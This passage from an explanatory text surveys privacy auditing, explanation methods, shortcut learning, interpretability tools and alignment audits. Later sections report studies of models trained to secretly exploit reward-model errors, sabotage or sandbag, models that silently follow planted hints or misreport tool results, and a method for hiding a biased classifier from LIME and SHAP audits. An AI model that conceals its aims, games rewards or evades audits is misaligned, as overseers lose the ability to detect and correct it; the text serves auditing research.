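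Auditors with access to the code can find errors without attacking a model. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, ran privacy software on two datasets that differed by one record, kept the random results the same, and looked for differences that should not be there. They found 13 privacy violations in 12 open-source libraries. For example, one library could reduce the noise to zero under certain settings, and another used its privacy budget twice but counted only one use.

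Auditing can also show whether synthetic data leak private information. Some organisations fine-tune a model on private text and publish only the text it generates. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, trained a second model on such generated text and tested it for the planted records. When the first model had no privacy protection, they could often tell which records the first model had trained on and reconstruct parts of some.

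An audit can disprove a privacy guarantee but cannot prove one. Modi and colleagues added a filter to private training that skips suspicious-looking records, and the ε measured by audits dropped to about zero while the proven ε stayed the same. They acknowledge that the filter may have made the model more private, or may only have defeated the existing audits.

### Measures without a guarantee

Developers who can't accept the loss of accuracy can use measures that reduce it less. Deduplication, which removes repeated text from the training data, is probably the most useful of these for language models. In the experiment by Noor and colleagues, Gemma 2 without any protection leaked 47% of the values that occurred five times and 88% of those that occurred ten times. In a separate test with 50 values, it leaked none that occurred once. But software that removes duplicate documents won't remove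 a phone number that appears in 50 different emails.

Regularisation methods, which aim to reduce overfitting, made members of the training data much harder to identify in tests by Jebreel and Sánchez, but did not hide them all. Clipping without noise has a similar aim but gives uneven results. With clipping, Llama 3.2 leaked almost none of the values repeated up to ten times but all of those repeated 50 times. For Gemma 3, clipping raised the share extracted at 50 repetitions from 62% to 83%.

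Hiding a classifier's confidence scores mainly slows attacks, since label-only attacks can estimate the scores. Output filters, which block text that matches the training data, have no effect on someone who has downloaded the weights. A filter that looks for exact matches also misses a private fact that has been reworded. The safeguards of commercial chatbots did not stop Ahmed and colleagues from extracting books.

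Unlearning means removing a record's influence from a trained model, for example because someone has withdrawn consent. Retraining without the record works but can take as much computation as the original training. It takes less if the developer has trained separate models on separate parts of the data, as in Deep Partition Aggregation, because only the model that used the record needs retraining. Other methods adjust the existing weights until the model stops producing the record. Their success is hard to verify, because text that is no longer the model's most probable answer may still come out once in a thousand attempts.

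It is also hard to know which records to remove. Noor and colleagues tested how well three common privacy scores predicted which planted values a model would leak, and the best had an AUC of only 0.69. Removing the most exposed records can also make others easier to identify, which Modi and colleagues call the "privacy onion" effect.

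## Why a classifier's decisions are hard to explain

A bank may be unable to tell an applicant why its classifier refused a loan, even if it trained the classifier on clean data and protected every record. People who call for interpretability in such cases want different things from it. The applicant wants the reason for one decision and, if they think the refusal was a mistake, grounds for an appeal. A regulator wants the general rule that applies to everyone, and the bank's engineers need a way to find faults in the model.

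One explanation rarely serves all these purposes. A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to an input that would lead to a different decision. For example, an applicant who was refused a loan might learn that the classifier would have approved it if their income had been €3,000 higher. This helps if they accept the refusal and plan to apply again, but much less if they want the bank to reverse it, because, as *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out, contesting a decision means changing one that has already been made. A regulator would also learn almost nothing from this explanation about how the bank treats other applicants.

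### What makes accurate models opaque

In a logistic regression, each link in an email adds the same amount to z, whatever else the email contains. In a more complex model, the effect of a link can depend on the sender, the wording and the time of day. The Windows malware detector in the backdoor experiments used 2,351 features, which form about 2.8 million pairs. A model can also combine three or more features.

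A classifier's features may mean nothing to people. *Malware Bytes* (Holt and Raff, 2024) describes malware classifiers that learn directly from a file's bytes instead of from human-designed features. These classifiers work surprisingly well, but a list of the most influential bytes is of little use to an analyst, because the byte 116 can be the letter "t", an instruction to jump to another part of a program, or a shade of grey in an icon.

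Equally accurate models can also make different decisions. Two spam filters that each classify 95% of messages correctly can disagree on up to 10% of them, if they never misclassify the same message. The test results give the operator no reason to prefer either filter, so part of the reason a message was blocked may be that the operator happened to choose one filter over the other.

Models can make the same decisions based on different features. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models whose predictions match and finds that the same explanation method credits different features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that some of this disagreement is unavoidable when features are correlated. For example, the number of links in an email and the number of websites it links to may carry nearly the same information. One training run may then produce a filter that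 relies on links, and the next a filter that relies on websites. A feature ranking that stays the same across both runs must be wrong about one of the filters, unless it leaves the two features unranked.

### Shortcuts

A model may also rely on a shortcut, a pattern that separates the classes in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. If the test data contain the same pattern, the model's accuracy on them won't reveal the shortcut.

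In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) found signs of this in VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for vulnerabilities in program code. They examined almost 40,000 code snippets used to train it to detect one kind of flaw, in which a program writes more data into a buffer (a reserved piece of memory) than the buffer can hold. Some buffer sizes occurred almost only in safe code. For example, of 116 buffers of size 32, 115 were in snippets without a vulnerability. An explanation method showed that the network relied heavily on brackets, commas and the placeholders that stand for numbers, many of which were buffer sizes.

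The placeholders hide the actual sizes, so this is only indirect evidence that the network used them. A comparison with a simpler model is more convincing. Arp and colleagues trained a linear classifier that only registers which three-token sequences a snippet contains. It was 18 times smaller than VulDeePecker and found 96.3% of the vulnerable snippets at a false positive rate of 2.9%, compared with 81.8% for VulDeePecker. The network had probably not learned to follow a program's logic. It couldn't have done so for some snippets, because preparing the data had removed the information needed to tell whether the buffer was too small.

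In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026), Roy and Minu looked for shortcuts in 3.6 million records of network traffic from smart devices. One machine sent 99.5% of the attack traffic, excluding one type of attack that passes through the victims' own devices. The dataset's creators also recorded the types of attack one after another, on different days. The table shows the average of the F1 scores for attacks and normal traffic. F1 combines precision with the true positive rate, and a perfect score is 100.

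| Model | All features except recording times | Traffic behaviour only | Behaviour and recording times |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 88.4 | 92.6 | 99.3 |
| Random forest (decision trees) | 89.1 | 92.6 | 97.4 |
| Neural network | 88.7 | 92.6 | 84.1 |
| Linear model | 89.9 | 90.6 | 90.6 |

Decision trees can pick out the days when attacks took place, so they scored almost perfectly with a rule that would not work on any later day. The linear model can only treat later traffic as more or less suspicious than earlier traffic, so it gained nothing. Removing all addresses, including the attacker's, changed the scores by at most about half a point, so the models did not need them. The scores for behaviour alone varied by about eight points between three ways of splitting the data, so the small differences between the first two columns may be due to chance.

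Shortcuts also occur in products. In July 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber showed they could get malware past the neural network in Cylance's antivirus product by adding certain strings to the end of a file. In their account, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, they trace the weakness to a strong bias in favour of one game. According to CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the researchers reported success with about 85% of the malicious files they tried, while Cylance found a rate of 50% in its own tests.

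### Gradient maps, LIME and Shapley values

In a post-hoc explanation, a separate method accounts for a classifier's decision after the classifier has made it. Most such methods give each feature a number that represents how much it influenced the score.

The simplest way to explain a classifier's decision is to calculate the gradient, the slope of the score with respect to each feature. Training also uses a gradient, but that one measures how the loss changes with the weights, which here stay fixed. For a photo, the slope of the score is one number per pixel, which a program can display as a picture called a gradient map or saliency map.

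Gradients have a weakness when a score is close to 0 or 1. For a logistic regression,

slope of the score for feature x = score × (1 − score) × w

After its first training step, the mail filter introduced earlier had a weight of 0.15 on spam words. A message with three spam words and two links scored 0.67, and the slope of the score with respect to spam words was 0.033. A message with 40 spam words and no links scores 0.998, but its slope is only 0.0004. Judged by the slope, spam words look almost irrelevant to this message, although they are the reason for its score. Integrated Gradients, a more elaborate method, avoids this problem by averaging the slopes between a baseline, such as a message with no spam words, and the actual input, then multiplying the average by the difference between the two.

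LIME (short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) doesn't need access to the inside of the model. It works in four steps:

1. It makes many slightly altered copies of the input.
2. It asks the classifier to score each copy.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
4. It fits a linear model to the scores and reports that model's coefficients.

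Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write the last step as choosing the linear model g that minimises

Σ [f(x′) − g(x′)]² × π(x′) + Ω(g)

Here f is the classifier, x′ is an altered copy, π is its weight, and Ω is a penalty for using many features. The result depends on how much the copies differ from the original. If a filter's score is 0.2 for two links, 0.5 for three and 0.8 for four or more, a fit to messages with two to four links gives an effect of 0.3 per link. If messages with eight or ten links are also weighted heavily, the estimated effect is smaller.

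Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. SHAP, the tool used earlier to choose a backdoor trigger, applies them to features. Suppose feature A alone raises a score by 0.4, feature B alone raises it by 0.2, and both together raise it by 1.0. The method adds the features in every possible order and measures how much each one raises the score when added.

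| Order | Credit for A | Credit for B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B, then A | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.4, which add up to the full 1.0. Together, the two features raise the score by 0.4 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the method splits this extra amount equally. A's value of 0.6 therefore differs from both effects an analyst might ask about: adding A to an otherwise average input raises the score by 0.4, and removing A when B is present lowers it by 0.8.

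For d features, the general formula is

credit for j = Σ [ |J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J with j) − v(J) ]

The sum covers every set J of the other features, and |J| is the number of features in the set. v(J) is the average score when the features in J keep their values and the rest take values from other records. Twenty features can form about a million sets, so for models with more features SHAP has to estimate the result from a sample.

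### Randomised models

An explanation of a model's decision should change if someone destroys what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise their training images.

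Plain gradients changed considerably in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which keeps only positive values as it traces a score back through the network, produced almost the same maps with random weights. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines without using a trained model. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had become random, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the label, no longer matched the original map.

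Later work weakened some of these verdicts. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) cites a finding that Integrated Gradients passes if the comparison takes the signs into account. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to random weights. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), even guided backpropagation passed on images designed so that different tasks depended on different parts of them. A method can therefore fail the original test because of the images used, but one that does ignore the model is still useless for finding faults in it.

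A saliency map can also pass such a test and still be inaccurate. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a comparison on chest X-rays in which all seven saliency methods did significantly worse than radiologists. The paper argues that researchers should test each combination of model and method, because a method that gives stable maps for one network may not for another.

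### A biased model with harmless explanations

Slack and colleagues showed how a company could hide a biased classifier from a regulator who checks it with LIME or SHAP. Both methods query the classifier with altered inputs, and many of these don't look like real people. Adding random noise to a defendant's record might produce someone with 2.4 previous convictions. The company can train a second classifier to recognise such inputs and then combine three models:

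decision = biased model's decision, if the input looks real; harmless model's decision, otherwise

The biased model makes the decisions about real people, while the explanations mostly describe the harmless model. Slack and colleagues tested this on records of 6,172 defendants from Florida, crime figures for US communities, and German loan applications. The biased models used only race or, for the loans, only gender. The table shows the results when the harmless model used a single feature.

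| Data | LIME explanations that shifted to the harmless feature | SHAP explanations that shifted away from race or gender | Decisions unchanged in the SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Loans | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The LIME version never changed the biased model's decision. The SHAP version sometimes misclassified real cases as altered ones and so lost some of the bias it was meant to hide.

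Researchers have since developed defences. *Crushing the Evidence* (2026) describes one from 2023 that detects models of this kind and filters out the unrealistic copies before the explanation method uses them. *SHLIME* (2025) combines LIME and SHAP and detects the hidden bias better than either method alone. However, the review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a proof that a company can still hide unfairness from an auditor who relies on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model. In the experiments by Slack and colleagues, comparing the decisions for real people of different races would have exposed the bias without any explanations.

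### When methods disagree, and what they cannot show

Different methods often give different explanations for the same decision. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which the median correlation between their feature rankings was below 0.5. It argues that much of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, not because they are faulty. A gradient measures how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, while SHAP compares the input with other records. Two methods contradict each other only if they use the same output, features and baseline, and the difference remains after more computation.

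*GRANITE* (2026) looks for regions of the input space where explanation methods agree. This could show users where the choice of method doesn't matter, but the methods can also agree on a wrong answer.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more basic limit on methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the credits it assigns to features add up to the difference between the score being explained and the baseline's average. It is linear, roughly, if each feature gets the credit it would get alone when features don't interact.

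Suppose a bank's classifier uses only income, the average score is 0.5, and an applicant scores 0.6. A complete explanation method, in which the features' credits add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average, has to credit income with 0.1. The credit is the same whether the score rises or falls as income increases from the applicant's level, so the applicant can't tell from it whether earning more would help.

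Bilodeau and colleagues extended this to models with many features. If a model can take sufficiently varied shapes, as neural networks can, then for any way of reading the credits,

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate

in the worst case, where a positive is a conclusion such as "the model is sensitive to this feature". Random guessing does equally well. They also assume that the baseline includes inputs that differ clearly from the one being explained.

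Real models might be easier to explain than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks trained on eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did much better than chance on images.

Someone with a precise question can query the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters near a given input, an auditor can change it at random n times and watch the score. The chance of detecting an effect is at least

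1 − (1 − 2ε / (L × δ))ⁿ

where ε is the smallest effect of interest, δ the range of the changes, and L the steepest slope the score can have. With ε = 1%, δ = 5% and L = 1, five queries give a 92% chance, and the test never raises a false alarm. The cost rises steeply when features can act together. Checking ten at once takes about 20,000 queries for a chance of over 90%.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) examines whether an explanation narrows down how a model might treat other inputs. A SHAP explanation of a decision tree does this if the user knows that the tree is shallow, but not if it could be any tree. Gradients likewise become informative when the user knows that the model's score changes slowly and smoothly. An operator could therefore make explanations more useful by also supplying a guarantee about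 how simple or stable the model is.

### Grounds for an appeal

Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. The applicant might cite this apparent mistake in an appeal. But Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, show that it proves only that the model is wrong about some applicants with similar data, not that the bank should have approved this applicant.

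Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that should lead a bank, by its own standards, to reverse a loan refusal. The evidence may show that the bank used wrong information about the applicant, that it ignored a fact that would have changed the outcome, or that other equally well-supported models would have approved the loan, so the refusal depended on an arbitrary choice. They argue that European data protection law already gives people some rights to such evidence.

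An applicant who knows the official reason for a decision may still be unable to challenge it. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives the example of someone who learns that the reason was "insufficient credit history" but can't check the assessment or compare it with similar cases. It lists lack of explanation as only one of five barriers to an appeal. People also need access to evidence, clear standards, somewhere to take their case, and an effective remedy.

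### Explanations in security work

Explanations have been more useful to developers looking for faults. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes an intrusion detector that relied on the "time to live" value, a counter that limits how far a packet can travel. Almost all the computers that produced the normal traffic had the same value because of how the university's network was built. LIME and SHAP gave only inconclusive hints of this shortcut. The researchers found it with Trustee, a tool that approximates a whole model with a small decision tree. After they collected new data, the tree revealed another shortcut. After another round of collection, they saw no obvious ones.

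Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues developed Trustee in *AI/ML for Network Security* (2022) because explanations of single decisions can mislead an operator, depending on which decisions the operator examines. They note that finding one shortcut shows that a model can't be trusted, but a model may be untrustworthy even if no shortcut is found.

Analysts may have to judge hundreds of alerts, and there is little evidence on whether explanations help them catch a classifier's mistakes or make them trust it too much. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies have measured how such information affects analysts' decisions. According to *ContextBuddy* (2025), recommendations with explanations can speed up decisions but may make people rely on them too much. Delaying the recommendation can reduce this overreliance, but experienced analysts may then ignore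 good advice. The ContextBuddy tool instead shows evidence for and against each type of attack without recommending an answer.

Security staff have similar worries about language models. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), they ranked over-reliance above invented facts as a concern, partly because a missed attack does much more harm than a false alarm. This ranking reflects their opinions rather than measured errors. The study suggests an experiment in which junior and senior analysts judge alerts under time pressure, with and without a model's reasoning, sources and confidence.

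### The case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should use models people can understand directly, such as short lists of rules or small decision trees. A post-hoc explanation can't match a complex model everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the complex model. The explanation is wrong wherever the two differ, and the person affected by a decision can't tell when that happens.

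*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes a similar argument and adds that the field grew up around low-stakes tasks such as advertising. As a warning, it describes how Google replaced the official air quality index with an outside company's secret model during the 2018 California wildfires. It argues that high-stakes decisions probably never require a black box, and criticizes most developers for not trying to build an interpretable model.

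The main objection to interpretable models is that they may be less accurate, especially on images, text and other raw data. A short rule about individual pixels or bytes can't describe a face or a virus, so the model has to learn more complicated features, which people struggle to understand. Jacobs and colleagues similarly say that replacing black boxes with interpretable models is generally impractical in network security because the data are too rich for people to design all the features by hand.

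Experiments on security data support both sides. The linear model that beat VulDeePecker suggests that developers sometimes choose a complex model unnecessarily. Arp and colleagues also compared Kitsune, an intrusion detector made of several neural networks, with a simple rule that only counted packets. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the rule detected 99.6% of the malicious traffic and Kitsune 88.2%. But the test data made detection easy, since normal traffic seemed to stop when the attack began.

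In Roy and Minu's study, the linear model's overall score on traffic behaviour was only two points below the others, but it detected just 29% of password-guessing traffic, compared with 98% for the random forest. An operator who looked only at the overall score could give up far more protection than intended.

Companies also object that an interpretable model would reveal their trade secrets. That is a reason not to publish the model, but an auditor could still examine it in confidence.

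Evasion is a more serious objection, because a spammer who can read the rules can write messages that comply with them. But keeping a model secret offers limited protection. The researchers who defeated Cylance's antivirus product found its weakness by analysing the software. In 2026, VPN Central's *Researchers decrypt Palo Alto Cortex XDR BIOC rules* reported that researchers had decrypted the product's detection rules and found exceptions broad enough for attackers to evade detection. Palo Alto Networks removed the exceptions, a step the researchers considered more important than strengthening the encryption.

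Secrecy matters more when people can easily change the features a classifier uses. Anyone can add text to a file, but a loan applicant can't easily fake ten years of repayments. The CERT Coordination Center expected attackers to still find features to manipulate after Cylance repaired its model, and advised customers to also use other layers of detection.

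## What can be learned from the inside of a large model

LIME and Shapley values relate a model's output to its input without examining the computation in between. Someone who has the weights can also examine the activations, the numbers that each layer of a neural network computes for a given input. The simplest approach is to find out what activates a single neuron, the unit that produces one of these numbers. This often fails because a neuron can respond to several unrelated things.

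### More features than neurons

A layer with 1,000 neurons can represent 1,000 features separately, one per neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) shows that small networks can store more features than they have neurons. They do this through superposition, in which each feature is represented as a direction, meaning a particular combination of neuron values, and the directions overlap.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with colours. Suppose a layer has only two neurons but has to represent red, green and blue. It can use three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

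| Colour | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 |
| Green | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Blue | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neither neuron stands for a colour. Neuron 1 responds to all three and has the same value for green and blue. But the two neurons together identify each colour. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gives the formulas for storing the features and reading them back:

x = W f

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

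Here f is the list of feature strengths, x is the activations, W is the directions, and b is a constant, which is 0 in this example. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. If only red is present, multiplying x by the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 0.

If red and green occur together, the network reads back 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both colours appear at half strength. If all three occur together, they cancel out, and the layer looks the same as when no colour is present. Superposition therefore works well only when few features are present at once. The experiments used very small networks, and *Toy Models of Superposition* says it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

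### Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

A linear probe is a classifier, often a logistic regression, that takes a model's activations as input. A researcher collects the activations for labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and trains the probe to tell them apart. The trained probe then scores new inputs for that one concept, in this case harmfulness. A probe can't detect a concept that nobody thought to label, and high accuracy shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it.

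A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It takes the activations h, converts them into a much longer list f in which nearly every number is zero, and reconstructs the activations from that list. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × Σ|fᵢ|

where ĥ is the reconstruction. The first term penalises reconstruction errors, the second penalises every non-zero number in f, and λ sets the balance. Ideally, each number in f then stands for one feature, which a person or another model names by looking at the texts that make it large.

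Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues point out in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that the sparsity penalty has unwanted side effects, such as making the autoencoder underestimate features. Suppose only one feature is present, with a strength of 1, and the penalty weight λ is 0.2. If the autoencoder's estimate is f, the loss is (1 − f)² + 0.2f, which is lowest at f = 0.9. Anything missing from the reconstruction also stays unexplained, and a list of features doesn't show how the model computes one feature from another.

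Circuit tracing is meant to show the steps a model takes to produce an answer. For one prompt and completion, it uses gradients to estimate how much each feature from a sparse autoencoder contributed to the completion, then maps these influences in an attribution graph. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In one test, a rigged calculation tool returned 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the difference. In the graph, an "ends in 91" feature from before the tool call contributed more to the answer than an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result. Such a graph covers only one answer to one prompt and leaves out whatever the autoencoder missed.

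Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also introduced the natural language autoencoder, in which one copy of the model describes an activation in words and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate. After training, the reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations. The descriptions are easy to read but sometimes contain false details, such as phrases that don't occur in the input text.

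### A practical test of sparse autoencoders

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful requests. They used activations from Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters, to train detectors on 4,046 examples. They then tested the detectors on 3,850 examples from other sources, which included new tricks for disguising harmful requests and new harmless tasks involving harmful-looking text, such as repeating it in capitals.

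A linear probe trained on the model's original activations had a nearly perfect AUC of more than 0.999 on the new examples. The best single feature from a sparse autoencoder couldn't separate even the training examples well. Detectors that combined about 20 features could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on the new examples. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, its AUC on the new examples was 0.04 to 0.05 lower, so the autoencoder had evidently discarded some of the relevant information.

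The autoencoder did expose a shortcut in the data. One of its best features responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless examples contained questions. Smith and colleagues fixed the data before the comparison, and the fix also helped the linear probe. They still consider sparse autoencoders useful for exploring data and unexplained failures, but gave further research on them a lower priority.

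*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) notes that a growing number of such negative results casts doubt on whether the features are meaningful.

### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can test auditing methods by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and asking others to find it. In a 2025 exercise, auditors examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a secret aim of exploiting errors in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during post-training. Its developers first trained it on documents about an invented research paper that listed 52 such errors, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors and conceal that it was doing so. The auditors had to find the common cause of its odd behaviour.

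*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams succeeded. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single AI agent solved the same task in 13% of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Searching the training data was one of the keys to success, so these results apply less to outside auditors, who rarely have the data.

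Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise without access to the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with a natural language autoencoder found the hidden aim 12–15% of the time, and agents without one less than 3%. The tool helped, but at least 85% of the audits that used it still failed.

*AuditBench* covers many more cases. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a preference for Russia's interests, and taught them not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per attempt and succeeded if any of them was right.

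| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Access to activations needed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Many texts for the model to continue, written by another model | No | 58.0% |
| Many messages that the model generates in the role of the user | No | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose first words another model supplies | No | 51.6% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

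The best tools needed only queries, although some chat services don't let users enter text in the ways these tools require. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. They helped the agent find one behaviour, scepticism towards AI regulation, in 8 of 16 attempts instead of 1, but with either of two query-only tools it found the behaviour in 15. On the models hardest to audit, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

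The success of query-only audits seems to depend on how much a model's outputs reveal. *How to train your model organism* (2026) studied clinical models with planted race or gender bias. Query-only audits succeeded more often on models whose outputs mentioned the bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find, because a short period of special training leaves odd content in the activations. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied unexpected behaviours that arose without such training. For each one, they edited the prompt, generated new responses and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. They then asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict which edits had changed how often it occurred.

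Opus made some predictions from the conversation alone. For others, it could also use sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders or activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. None of these tools improved its predictions for either model studied. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The natural language autoencoder stated this connection for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

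Karvonen and colleagues didn't allow tools that change activations, because using them is close to running the experiment. Their result therefore doesn't cover every method, but it shows that success with planted behaviours is weak evidence of success with natural ones.

### Why written reasoning is an incomplete record

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. People can read this text without special tools, but it may be an incomplete explanation of the answer. The text is itself an output, and the model computes each token from activations that the text doesn't show. Training that rewards only correct answers doesn't ensure that the text mentions every influence.

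Researchers test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a note that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open models on 498 questions and cites earlier figures for two models. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran a similar test.

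| Model | Source | Used hints that the model mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 study cited by Young | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 study cited by Young | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chua and Evans | 59% |
| DeepSeek model without reasoning training | Chua and Evans | 7% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash, lowest of 12 | Young | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, highest of 12 | Young | 89.9% |

The two results for DeepSeek-R1 show how much the figures depend on the test. They also depend on the grading method, since three ways of grading the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Young also found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained words acknowledging the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answer misses most of these acknowledgements.

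In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), Dhoot tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Some hints gave a wrong answer directly, while others required a calculation. All the models silently followed simple hints more often than they chose the same answer without a hint. The difference ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points and was largest for GPT-5.5. For hints that required a calculation, the difference was at most 5 points, and models that used these hints generally wrote out the calculation. This is encouraging for monitoring difficult tasks, but some models wrote out calculations they could do silently, so further training could remove this habit.

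Agents raise another problem because much of what they process comes from emails, files and tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models information about a user's preferences, such as political views. When the models adapted their answers to these preferences, all 15 stated this less often, by 8 to 77 percentage points, if the information came from a tool instead of the user's message.

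Reasoning can be unreliable even when no hints are planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to contradictory questions and justify it differently each time.

Some researchers think these tests make written reasoning look worse than it is. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a text that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false. Models mentioned more of the hints when given more room to reason, up to 90% in some settings. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had a language model rate the written reasoning of several leading models on hard problems. The ratings were high for whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Emmons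 and colleagues add that such ratings don't replace tests with models that deliberately evade monitoring.

### Useful for audits, but no certificate

These methods are worth using in audits partly because they have helped to find faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Natural language autoencoders suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker, and Anthropic's researchers then found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses into English. The same tool suggested that the model recognised 26% of the problems in a programming benchmark as a test, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. An auditor needs to know this because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

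In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not accuse either of the two harmless ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors could not reliably tell models that tried to hide their abilities from harmless ones.

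Karvonen and colleagues also question how much the tools added in published cases such as the Russian answers. They found that a language model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

Even a good audit that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. Suppose 10% of models had a hidden behaviour, and an audit detected 58% of these without ever raising a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance of a hidden behaviour would fall from 10% to 4.5%. If the audit detected only 22%, the average success rate for the hardest models in *AuditBench*, the chance would fall only to 8%. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that no efficient test can find certain backdoors in some simple models. Auditors can use the tools to find leads, because they can check a suspicious finding by other means, but they can't use them to certify that a model is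 safe.

### What a deployer can learn from queries

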